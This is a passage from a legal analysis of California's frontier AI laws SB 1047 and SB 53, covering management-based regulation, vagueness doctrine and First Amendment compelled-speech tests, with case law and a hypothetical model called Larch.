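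The duty to publish a justification makes it more embarrassing to weaken a promise, if readers notice the change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that the developers' own accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes. Zhu counted a change as unidentified even if the developer mentioned the general subject but not what changed. Without those cases, the figure falls to 30 percent. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact figures need some caution. Zhu's legal point doesn't depend on them, because a developer can justify changing its framework without listing each promise it weakened. Zhu proposes requiring such a list.

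Comparing a developer's framework with its rivals' is more promising. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework a score of 18 percent, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. If a developer says that nobody could make a particular commitment, a critic can therefore name a competitor that already has. SB 53's common list of topics should make such comparisons easier. But some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones, so comparison can also lower standards.

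Customers and investors can demand more than the law requires. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that companies that fail to comply may lose public goodwill. A bank that plans to build on Larch could refuse to sign a contract until it sees a specific commitment on security. Customers have less reason to press for protection against a pandemic, because most victims would never have bought the product. This pressure is therefore likely to be strongest on topics such as cybersecurity, where the buyer would bear much of the loss.

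A developer can also publish promises that satisfy demanding readers without making all of them enforceable. Zhu notes that Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework alongside its older, voluntary safety policy. If a developer designates one document as its framework under SB 53, the duty to comply may not extend to promises it makes only in another. The ban on false statements would still cover its claims about managing catastrophic risk in either document, but changing its mind about a voluntary promise would not necessarily make the original statement false.

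*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, takes a more favourable view. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and praises it for holding developers to their safety commitments. That is a good argument for enforcing promises like the one about threshold X, but it doesn't explain why a cautious company would keep making them.

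### When self-written plans work

Researchers call this approach management-based regulation, in which the state requires a company to assess its own risks and plan how to manage them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) puts almost all Western AI regulation so far in this category. The approach is older in food safety, where producers must identify where contamination could occur and decide how to control it.

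*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, sets out the theory behind requiring companies to plan. A regulator can prescribe a technology, which works well if companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all. If it can measure the outcome, it can instead set a target, such as a limit on emissions. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense when they differ too much for a single solution and the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome.

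Frontier AI fits both conditions. Developers use different methods and release their models in different ways, and nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. But the difficulty of measuring that probability also makes a bad plan hard to detect. Coglianese and Lazer recognised that a company's interests may differ from the public's, so a regulator may still have to check that the planning is serious.

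Lori Bennear tested the approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data from about 31,000 US manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted laws in the 1990s that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Plants covered by these laws cut their releases more than other plants, although the benefit seemed to fade after about six years. The result suggests that requiring managers to study a problem can change what a company does, even if the state doesn't choose the solution.

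The record of these pollution-planning laws is weaker evidence for SB 53, because plants reported their toxic releases to a federal inventory every year, so regulators and researchers could see whether the plans were helping. California has no equivalent figure for catastrophic risk. Some of the laws also bound companies less tightly than SB 53 does. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write plans but not to carry them out, so a manager could list an ambitious option without creating a legal duty to pursue it. SB 53 makes the plan binding, which gives the state something to enforce but makes it riskier for a company to be candid.

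*Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair's study of Australian coal mining, describes a different weakness. Head offices had introduced safety systems, but the results varied from mine to mine. Where workers and middle managers distrusted senior management, they often kept the paperwork in order without changing how they worked. An AI developer could have the same problem if its policy staff write the framework and its engineers see the tests as an obstacle to release. SB 53 requires the company to describe the internal governance that will put the framework into practice, but a description won't show whether the engineers take the tests seriously.

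## Whether the duties were too vague to enforce

Throughout 2024, critics of SB 1047 complained that developers could not tell what it required. Legislators can vote against a bill because it is unclear, but a court can strike down a law for vagueness only if it is so unclear that it violates the Constitution. No court ruled on SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed it. Older Supreme Court cases and two 2026 rulings on other California technology laws give a fair idea of how a challenge would have gone, and of how one against SB 53 might go.

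### How courts test for vagueness

The rule against vague laws comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. It requires laws to give the public fair notice and to limit arbitrary enforcement.

The Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) on fair notice grounds. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words and brief nudity on television. It tightened its policy in 2004, then applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast before the change. The Court set aside the Commission's decisions against both networks because they could not have known about the new policy when they broadcast the programmes.

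How much clarity the Constitution requires depends on the kind of law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop in a Chicago suburb challenged a local rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the rule and explained how strict the test for vagueness should be. The test is looser for business regulation, since companies can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more uncertainty when the penalties are civil, because the consequences are less severe than those of a criminal conviction. Punishing only people who knew what they were doing can make up for some unclear wording. The test is stricter when a law might deter people from speaking.

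In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch criticized the distinction between civil and criminal penalties, pointing out that some civil penalties are harsher than many criminal ones. SB 1047's penalties could have exceeded $100 million, so a developer challenging the bill as too vague would probably have cited his opinion.

A law can use words like "reasonable" without being unconstitutionally vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to something a person actually did. The part of a sentencing law it struck down in that case instead made judges estimate the risk posed by an imaginary "ordinary" version of a crime. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), however, the Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to charge an "unreasonable" price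 for necessities, because the law gave grocers no standard for judging their prices.

### The unclear parts of the March 2024 text

In its April 2024 analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee called SB 1047's language "arguably overly vague". It accepted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but worried that the word appeared in too many of the bill's definitions and duties.

The March text used it in the test for a positive safety determination, the duty to install safeguards, the requirements a developer had to place on anyone building new models from its own, and the ban on risky releases. A developer could make a defensible judgement at each step, and a court could still disagree with one of them.

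It was also hard to tell which models the bill covered. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the March text covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The comparison relied on benchmarks "commonly used" to measure general performance, and the committee asked who would decide which benchmarks qualified. The final text replaced this comparison with thresholds for computing power and cost.

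The duty to follow "covered guidance" was more vulnerable than either of these. A developer could look up the federal and state guidance, but the bill did not name the standards bodies or the industry best practices that also counted. Those best practices included whatever safety practices the developers of comparable models followed, and AI companies keep some of their safety testing secret. A developer might therefore have had a legal duty to follow a practice it could not read about.

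The practices could also conflict. Suppose two companies compete with the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections. One fine-tunes every new model on dangerous biology to see how much it can learn. The other refuses because the fine-tuned copy would itself be dangerous. The March text required a developer without a positive safety determination to "implement all covered guidance", but Larch's developer could not have followed both practices. The Attorney General could have faulted it for either choice, and the doctrine is meant to prevent that kind of discretion.

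Wiener told the committee that the definition was deliberately open-ended because the field was changing and nobody could yet list every suitable guideline or organisation. That is a good reason to write a flexible standard, but not to make companies implement everything in a collection that nobody could list. The committee asked for concrete benchmarks to give developers clear direction and let prosecutors hold them to it. Those aims are close to the two parts of the constitutional test, though the committee offered them as drafting advice.

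The legislature then fixed most of the problem. The April amendments narrowed the definition, and from June developers only had to consider outside guidance. A company can comply with a duty to consider two conflicting practices by studying both and recording why it chose one.

### Complaints that were not constitutional claims

Many of the industry's objections to unclear wording would not have helped it in court. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that regulatory uncertainty would discourage innovation and that California should wait for the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work. Legislators could reasonably have agreed, but a court cannot strike down a law because it discourages innovation or comes too early.

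Chamber of Progress called the certification requirements "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable". A law can be broad or unworkable without being vague. For example, a ban on training any model with more than 10^26 operations would be extremely broad, but developers would know exactly what it prohibited.

Vagueness doctrine also doesn't protect a company just because its own case is difficult. Developers might have disagreed about whether two weeks of biological testing was reasonable, just as doctors disagree about whether a colleague should have ordered a scan. Courts routinely decide such cases under negligence law.

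### Would the final SB 1047 have survived?

The most useful comparison is Judge Milan Smith's (2026) opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a children's privacy case, for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act prohibits online businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they know, or have reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The panel found that this rule and several related ones were probably too vague, and kept in place an order blocking them.

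The state had given clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser. Smith thought these were extreme cases, and that the law did not clarify harder ones such as lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. A service with millions of young users could violate the rule if it harmed a single child. The knowledge requirement did not make the rule clearer, because a business cannot know that it is causing material detriment if nobody can say what that means.

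The ruling shows that a business law with only civil penalties can still be struck down for vagueness, which should concern defenders of SB 1047. But nearly all of SB 1047's critical harms were extreme. The bill left "mass casualties" undefined and included a catch-all for comparable harms, which created some uncertainty about borderline cases, but neither provision could plausibly be read to cover harms as minor as hurt feelings.

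"Unreasonable risk" would have been harder to defend. A developer could have compared itself to the grocers in *L. Cohen Grocery* and argued that the bill banned releasing a model above an unspecified level of risk. The state could have replied that the grocers faced criminal charges, while SB 1047's ban carried civil penalties, and only where there was harm or an imminent threat. It could also have cited *Johnson*, because the ban applied to an actual model that a developer had built and tested. The March requirement to assess a model before training was closer to the imaginary crime that troubled the Court in *Johnson*.

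The state would probably have defeated a vagueness challenge to the final bill as a whole. A developer accused of misjudging one risk might have done better by arguing that the bill was too vague as applied to that risk. If a court had treated publishing a model as speech, it would have applied a stricter vagueness test, which would have strengthened both arguments.

### How much the August amendments helped

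Courts are least willing to tolerate unclear wording when a law can send someone to prison, and removing the penalty of perjury took away that possibility. An officer charged with falsely swearing that safeguards were reasonable could have argued that the bill never made clear what "reasonable" meant, so there was no definite fact to lie about. After August, the state could no longer have brought that charge under the bill itself.

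But the amendment probably did more to reassure executives than to reduce the constitutional risk. Perjury already required proof that the officer knew the statement was false, and under *Hoffman Estates* a knowledge requirement reduces a law's vagueness. An email in which the officer admitted that the company had run no tests would have given a prosecutor a strong case under any definition of "reasonable".

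The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care also made the duty less vague. The Civil Code's general duty of ordinary care dates from 1872, so judges and juries have long experience with the idea, and a developer's lawyer could have looked up how they apply it. The four factors in the final text provided further guidance.

A law can be vague even when it uses a familiar legal phrase. In *NetChoice*, California argued that businesses could understand "the best interests of children" because family courts already use that standard. Smith rejected this. A family judge applies the standard to one child after hearing the evidence, whereas a website would have to apply it in advance to every child who might visit. Reasonable care is easier to apply in advance. Courts judge it case by case too, but carmakers and drug companies have long had to exercise it toward customers they will never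 meet.

SB 1047's earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", would probably have survived a vagueness challenge as well, so the August amendments reduced a risk that was already fairly low. The children's privacy law has a similar requirement. Businesses must estimate users' ages "with a reasonable level of certainty" appropriate to the risks, unless they give all users the protections meant for children. According to Smith, the district court thought the vagueness challenge to this requirement was unlikely to succeed, even though it accepted the challenges to the rules about detriment and best interests.

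### SB 53 and the ruling on training data

SB 53 relies much less on the word "reasonable", because its main duty is to publish a document covering ten topics. AB 2013, a similar California law for training data, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained personal information.

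PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025 and posted a short disclosure the next day. xAI argued, among other things, that the law was too vague. The state responded that it gave "sufficient guidance", according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He also rejected xAI's First Amendment argument for suspending it, which the next section covers.

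The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes Bernal's opinion at length. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but a precise list of required information followed it. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI used the word with ease throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that people in the industry found it ambiguous.

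xAI also objected that the list was not exhaustive, so a company could never know whether it had disclosed enough. Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit had upheld criteria with no list of factors at all, so an incomplete list was probably clear enough.

Bernal left other questions open. AB 2013 refers in some places to data used to "train" a model and in others to data used in its "development", and he wanted more evidence about what the legislature meant and how the industry uses these terms. xAI had also asked whether the law covered systems that a company licenses from someone else. He declined to answer because xAI was challenging the law only as it applied to xAI and had not alleged that it had any such systems.

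The ruling is preliminary, and Bernal said that later evidence might change the result. xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. But the decisions they cited were about disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, so their doubts may have little to do with vagueness. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

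Bernal's reasoning suits SB 53's framework duty well. A developer can see the ten topics and choose its own approach to each. It would also struggle to claim that it didn't understand "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines the phrase with figures for deaths, injuries and damage, and OpenAI defined it in its safety policy in 2023, two years before SB 53 became law.

### The word "material" in SB 53

The Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice* eight days after Bernal's ruling. The case is a greater danger to SB 53 because the law uses "material" in its definition of catastrophic risk, its duty to publish changes to a framework and its ban on false or misleading statements.

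A challenger would point out that SB 53 does not say how likely a disaster must be before the risk is material. Suppose Larch's developer estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance that the model will help cause one. One lawyer might call that immaterial, while another might call it alarming given the number of people who could die. The developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by describing the estimate in its framework and explaining how it handles risks of that size.

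The uncertainty matters more for public statements, because the ban on false statements restricts speech directly and courts would test its wording more strictly. "Material" has a settled meaning for statements in other areas of law. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact left out of a document sent to shareholders is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. SB 53 doesn't specify whose decision counts. A false claim about pathogen testing might matter far more to an emergency planner than to a customer who wants help with spreadsheets. A court could settle this by looking at the law's purpose, public safety. The defence for honest and reasonable statements would also protect a company that had made a sensible guess.

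### When the company's own text is unclear

A developer accused of breaking its framework would struggle to argue that it lacked notice of the framework's terms, because it wrote them and can change them at any time. The vagueness doctrine also applies only to what governments write, so an ambiguous promise in a framework would not normally make SB 53 unconstitutional.

The developer could still argue that its framework was ambiguous and that it followed one fair reading. Suppose Larch's framework promises that outside biologists will "test the model for six weeks". The company hires three biologists, who each test the model two days a week for six weeks. The Attorney General says the promise meant six weeks of full-time work, and the company says it meant only that the testing would last six weeks.

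Existing law gives judges two ways to handle unclear wording, and they favour opposite sides. If other methods of interpreting a contract fail to settle its meaning, California's Civil Code requires courts to read the unclear language against the party that caused the uncertainty, which here would be the developer. But a court deciding whether to hold someone in contempt for disobeying an order gives them the benefit of a fair doubt about what the order required.

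The contract rule seems the better fit because the developer chose its own words, while a person in contempt usually had to follow a judge's. It would also discourage companies from writing ambiguous promises and later choosing the less demanding meaning. A judge might still hesitate to penalise a company for a reading its staff honestly held before the dispute began. In that case, the judge could find that the company broke its promise but set the penalty far below the maximum.

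## Whether the state can compel developers to write about risk

A law that tells companies exactly what to write can still violate the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech. SB 53 requires developers to write about the dangers of their own models, as SB 1047 would have. Whether a court would allow this depends mainly on which of three tests it applies.

### The three tests

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the tests, which range from very hard to fairly easy for a state to pass.

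Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when the government dictates what someone must say, and laws rarely survive it. The state has to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, so a court will ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned an electric utility from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it. But the Court struck down the ban because it restricted more speech than necessary, including advertisements for efficient equipment that would not have increased energy use.

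The easiest test for a state to meet, which most disclosure laws pass, comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him say so. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

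Suppose a state is worried about sugar. If it makes cafés print the grams of sugar next to each drink, a court would probably apply *Zauderer*. If it bans advertisements for large milkshakes, the court would apply *Central Hudson*. If it makes every café publish an essay on how much sugar harms society, the court would apply strict scrutiny and the state would almost certainly lose.

A disclosure law's chances therefore depend on whether the speech is commercial and, if it is, whether it is factual and uncontroversial. Both questions are unsettled. The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, which fits an advertisement better than a report required by law. Some judges would also limit *Zauderer* to correcting deceptive advertising, though the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in 2019.

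### When a fact is controversial

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law on crisis pregnancy centres, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. The law required licensed centres to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and giving a phone number. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

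The Court also rejected a rule requiring centres without a medical licence to disclose that they had none, even though this was a plain fact about the centres themselves. California had not shown that women were being misled, and the required notice was so long, and in so many languages, that it could drown out a centre's own advertisement.

The majority added that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. California could use that passage to defend SB 53. But a warning label usually describes a danger that experts already accept, while a developer assessing a new model is estimating the danger.

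Lower courts have since treated scientific questions, as well as political ones, as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast a 2019 ruling that let a city require phone shops to warn customers about radiation with later rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. Those cancer warnings fell outside *Zauderer* because scientists disagreed about the risks. Experts disagree at least as much about how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

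### The two Ninth Circuit rulings of 2024

*NetChoice v. Bonta*, the children's privacy case discussed in the previous section on vagueness, had already been before the Ninth Circuit in August 2024, in an appeal about a different part of the law. That part required a business, before launching an online service that children were likely to use, to write a report on how the service might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to make a plan to reduce the risks. The Attorney General could demand the report, but the public would not see it.

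The panel held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment. The law made businesses give opinions on what content might harm children and then act on those opinions, which in the panel's view turned them into censors for the state. The panel applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less intrusive alternatives, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters. Keeping the reports confidential did not change the result, because the state was still forcing businesses to create them.

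But the panel suggested that a duty to measure certain risks of a service and disclose them to the government might be acceptable. It objected to this law because the risk at issue was that children would see speech the state disliked.

Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a California law that required large social media platforms to send the Attorney General two reports a year, for publication, on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The trial judge had upheld the requirement under *Zauderer*. The appeal panel applied strict scrutiny and ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional, because a company that says whether a particular kind of post counts as hate speech is taking a position in a political argument.

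The panel distinguished these reports from a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies, which it said "may be commercial speech". According to a brief that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed in the later xAI case, the panel considered a company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies" to be different in kind from the policies themselves. This distinction matters for SB 53, which requires developers to publish both their policies and the reasons for them.

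### Emissions figures and climate risks

The closest parallel to SB 53's risk reports comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate disclosure case that the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes the two California laws in the case. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53, to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

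The panel voted two to one to let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. These are facts about a company's operations that investors can use, so the panel treated them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

The panel thought, however, that California probably could not require a company to disclose emissions by its suppliers and customers. It considered those emissions too remote from the company's own operations and investors' decisions for the disclosures to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.

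California probably could not require the climate risk reports either. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025) explains that the reports had to cover governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The trial court had treated them as commercial speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the appeals panel objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their business. In the panel's view, they would have to express value-laden views on a politically contested subject within a framework the state had chosen.

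A lawyer challenging SB 53 would start with this case because those four subjects are close to the ten topics of a frontier AI framework, which also include governance and the management of uncertain risks.

The ruling is preliminary and could still change. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) gives 23 November as the deadline for asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253, since he did not think company-wide emissions figures became commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. SB 53 would be harder to defend under his view than under the majority's.

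### xAI's challenge to the training data law

The main test so far of an AI disclosure law is xAI's suit against AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Besides the vagueness claim covered in the previous section, xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. Judge Bernal found the trade secret claim too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), which notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty.

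Bernal started from the Ninth Circuit's position that strict scrutiny applies to a compelled public disclosure unless the speech is commercial. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, he found the training data disclosure probably commercial because it helps people decide whether to use xAI's model or another one. On this reasoning, a disclosure can be commercial speech without proposing a sale, if it informs an "actual or potential" transaction.

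xAI claimed that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data, and so to influence what models say. Bernal pointed out that the language xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself, and that the law does not ask developers to discuss bias.

He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He seemed inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has mostly used it for misleading advertisements. He instead applied *Central Hudson*, a stricter test than California wanted, and decided it was too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He refused to suspend the law, but said xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

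On appeal, xAI argues that its summaries cannot be commercial speech because they propose no transaction and it has no economic motive to publish them. The nonprofit replies in its brief that a tobacco company has no economic motive to mention cancer either. It relies on *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), an opinion by Judge Koh about an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information to a state agency, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret. The panel treated these reports as commercial speech because they gave product-specific economic information and expressed no independent message. When the nonprofit filed its brief in July 2026, an application to put that ruling on hold was pending at the Supreme Court.

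xAI also compares AB 2013 to the social media law in *X Corp.* It points to two items that ask about purpose: how the datasets further the intended purpose of the AI system, and why the developer cleaned or modified them. The nonprofit answers that nobody argues about why companies clean data. This is convincing for AB 2013, but it would be a poor defence of a law that asks why a company thinks its model is safe enough to release.

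California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves an "important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the November hearing that Atkins reported, and they had published no decision by late that month.

A win for California would only partly help SB 53, because a developer can count its datasets and report when it collected them, but it can only estimate the probability that someone will use its model to start a pandemic.

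### Four documents under the tests

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to connect disclosures to AI products and their development or use, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. They were writing mainly about training data, but their advice is also useful for comparing the documents in SB 1047 and SB 53.

| Document | Fact or judgement? | Whose categories? | How close to a sale? |
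|---|---|---|---|
| Certified safety finding, early SB 1047 | A judgement that the developer can exclude a hazardous capability | The state's | Distant: filed with a state office, possibly before the model exists |
| Statement of compliance, final SB 1047 | Two risk judgements and a factual account of how the officer checked | The state's | Distant: sent to the Attorney General |
| Frontier AI framework, SB 53 | Mostly facts about what the company does | The state's topics, the company's thresholds and methods | Fairly close: customers can read it, though it also covers internal use |
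| Published risk summaries, SB 53 | A mixture of test results and judgements | The state's definition of catastrophic risk, the company's methods | Close: published with each new model |

The certified safety finding is weak on all three points. It required a developer to swear to a prediction, the prediction was about a danger that the state had defined, and because the model had not been trained, the developer could not have been informing customers about it.

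But a developer could carry out the bill's duties instead of making this claim. A state can often ask people to vouch for facts that entitle them to a benefit, as taxpayers do when they claim a deduction. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), however, the Supreme Court ruled against California for denying a property tax exemption to veterans who refused to sign an oath that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. That oath had nothing to do with the veterans' property, whereas SB 1047's certificate concerned the danger that justified the duties. Still, developers without the exemption had to describe their models' hazardous capabilities in the annual certification, so they could avoid claiming that a model was safe but could not avoid writing about its risks.

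Every covered developer that released a model would have had to file a statement of compliance. The California Legislature's final text would have required two risk assessments. The one on whether the safety protocol might fail is the hardest requirement to defend in any of the four documents, because it would have made a company criticise its own plan.

The filing resembles the confidential reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *NetChoice*. It went to the Attorney General, covered risks that the state had chosen and required opinions about them. California's best reply would have been that helping someone build a biological weapon is a different kind of risk from showing a child an upsetting video. The *NetChoice* panel had suggested that states could require companies to report some kinds of risk. The challenger would have answered that some of this danger also comes from information,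 since a model helps with a weapon partly by explaining how to make one.

If strict scrutiny had applied, preventing mass casualties would surely have been a compelling interest. California would have had more trouble showing that it needed the officer's opinions when it could have asked for the test results, which the bill already required developers to keep in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Removing the penalty of perjury in August did not help California's case, because the state would still have been compelling companies to write the assessments, even if they were unsworn.

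The officer's account of how they checked compliance would have been legally safer because it is a factual record of which documents they read and whom they consulted, although an ordinary customer would not have seen it.

Of the four, a framework is the closest to the existing policies that *X Corp.* suggested a state could make a company disclose. If Larch's developer tests its models for six weeks before release, a sentence saying so describes the company's own conduct and need not express a view on whether AI threatens humanity. SB 53 supplies the topics, but the developer sets its own thresholds and can choose its own words for nearly everything except "catastrophic risk". Customers can use the framework to compare suppliers, much as Bernal expected them to use training data summaries.

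It is still unclear whether SB 53 would survive a compelled-speech challenge. A developer with no safety policy to disclose must create one, and a company that thinks catastrophic risk from AI is science fiction must still write about managing it. The law also requires developers to write about their internal use of models, which is hard to connect to any sale.

The part of SB 53's framework duty most vulnerable to legal challenge may be the requirement that a developer publish a justification for any material change. It compels a company to disclose its reasons, which *X Corp.* distinguished from its policies. A court could strike down this requirement and leave the duty to publish the changed framework in place. Companies could then weaken their promises without explaining why, although readers could still compare the old and new versions.

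The September 2025 amendments had mixed effects on this problem. Removing the July draft's questions about a developer's reasons for deploying a model and trusting its evidence made the law easier to defend. But replacing "specific detail" with a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic did not have the same benefit. The number of days between two assessments is a fact, and a company's general approach to risk is more likely to include opinions. (The next section considers whether these rulings influenced the drafters.)

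**The published risk summaries.** In its summary of the risk assessments for Larch, the developer might publish either of these sentences:

> In a six-week trial, volunteers using Larch completed 14 of 40 laboratory steps, and volunteers using a search engine completed 12.

> We consider the risk that Larch will contribute to mass deaths to be low.

The first sentence is close to a company's emissions figures because it reports a measurement of the company's own product, which a hospital considering Larch might want to know. The second is closer to the climate reports that California probably cannot require, because to write it the company has to predict what strangers will do with the model and judge how much danger is acceptable.

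SB 53 does not specify what kind of statement a summary must contain. California could therefore argue that the law only requires a company to report work it has already done under its own framework, including any conclusions it reached. This is a good argument, because reporting that an assessment found low risk is partly a statement of historical fact. The challenger would reply that the law requires the developer to describe how it assesses these risks in the first place, and that an opinion is still an opinion when it is called a "result".

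The link to a product also helps the state. SB 53's summaries accompany a particular model when customers are deciding whether to use it, while SB 261 required companies to report how climate change might affect their whole business. But much of the risk depends on third parties who misuse the model, and the Ninth Circuit was reluctant to treat reports on third parties' emissions as commercial speech. A developer, however, can test how much its own model helps a criminal, whereas a company reporting its suppliers' emissions may have to rely on the suppliers' data or on industry averages.

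The summaries of risk from internal use that SB 53 requires developers to send to the Office of Emergency Services have no such link to customers. If a company uses a model only to write its own software, the summary may not relate to any transaction. The public also cannot read the summaries, and under *NetChoice*, that confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment problem. Whatever their value for safety, the summaries are among the hardest parts of SB 53 to defend as commercial speech.

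### What the state would have to prove

Even if a court treated all of SB 53's documents as commercial speech, California might need evidence that they do some good. In the climate case, the panel relied on studies finding that companies cut their emissions by about 7 to 8 percent when they had to report them. It rejected the state's separate claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because California had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

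No one can count the catastrophes that a published risk assessment prevented, but the state could show that frameworks help customers compare developers, or that companies test more carefully when they have to publish the results. Evidence that developers have broken voluntary promises would also help the state's case.

Under strict scrutiny, a challenger could argue that to make models safer, the state should require safeguards and leave companies free to say what they like about them. The panel in the climate case reasoned similarly that California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, which would have burdened speech less than requiring risk reports. SB 1047's duty of care came close to requiring safeguards directly. SB 53 burdens businesses less, but it is more open to this argument because it relies on making them write about risk. California could answer that nobody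 yet knows which safeguards to require, so it needs information first.

### Penalising a broken promise

The state's position is stronger once a framework exists. If Larch's developer cut its promised testing short, the Attorney General would seek a penalty for the missing tests. The company's words would be evidence of what it had to do, as in an ordinary contract case.

In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a source could sue newspapers for breaking a promise to keep his name secret. Dan Cohen, who was working on a Republican campaign in Minnesota, had given reporters court records about a rival candidate in return for that promise. Editors at two newspapers overruled the reporters and printed his name, and he lost his job. The newspapers argued that the First Amendment protected their right to publish true information. The Court allowed Cohen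 to sue under a general state law on promises that other people rely on. The newspapers had chosen to make the promise, so the restriction on what they could print was "self-imposed".

In one way, SB 53 is easier to defend than Cohen's claim. A court upholding Cohen's claim would have punished the newspapers for publishing something. Under SB 53, a court would usually penalise an AI developer for failing to test, secure or withhold a model, which is mostly conduct rather than speech.

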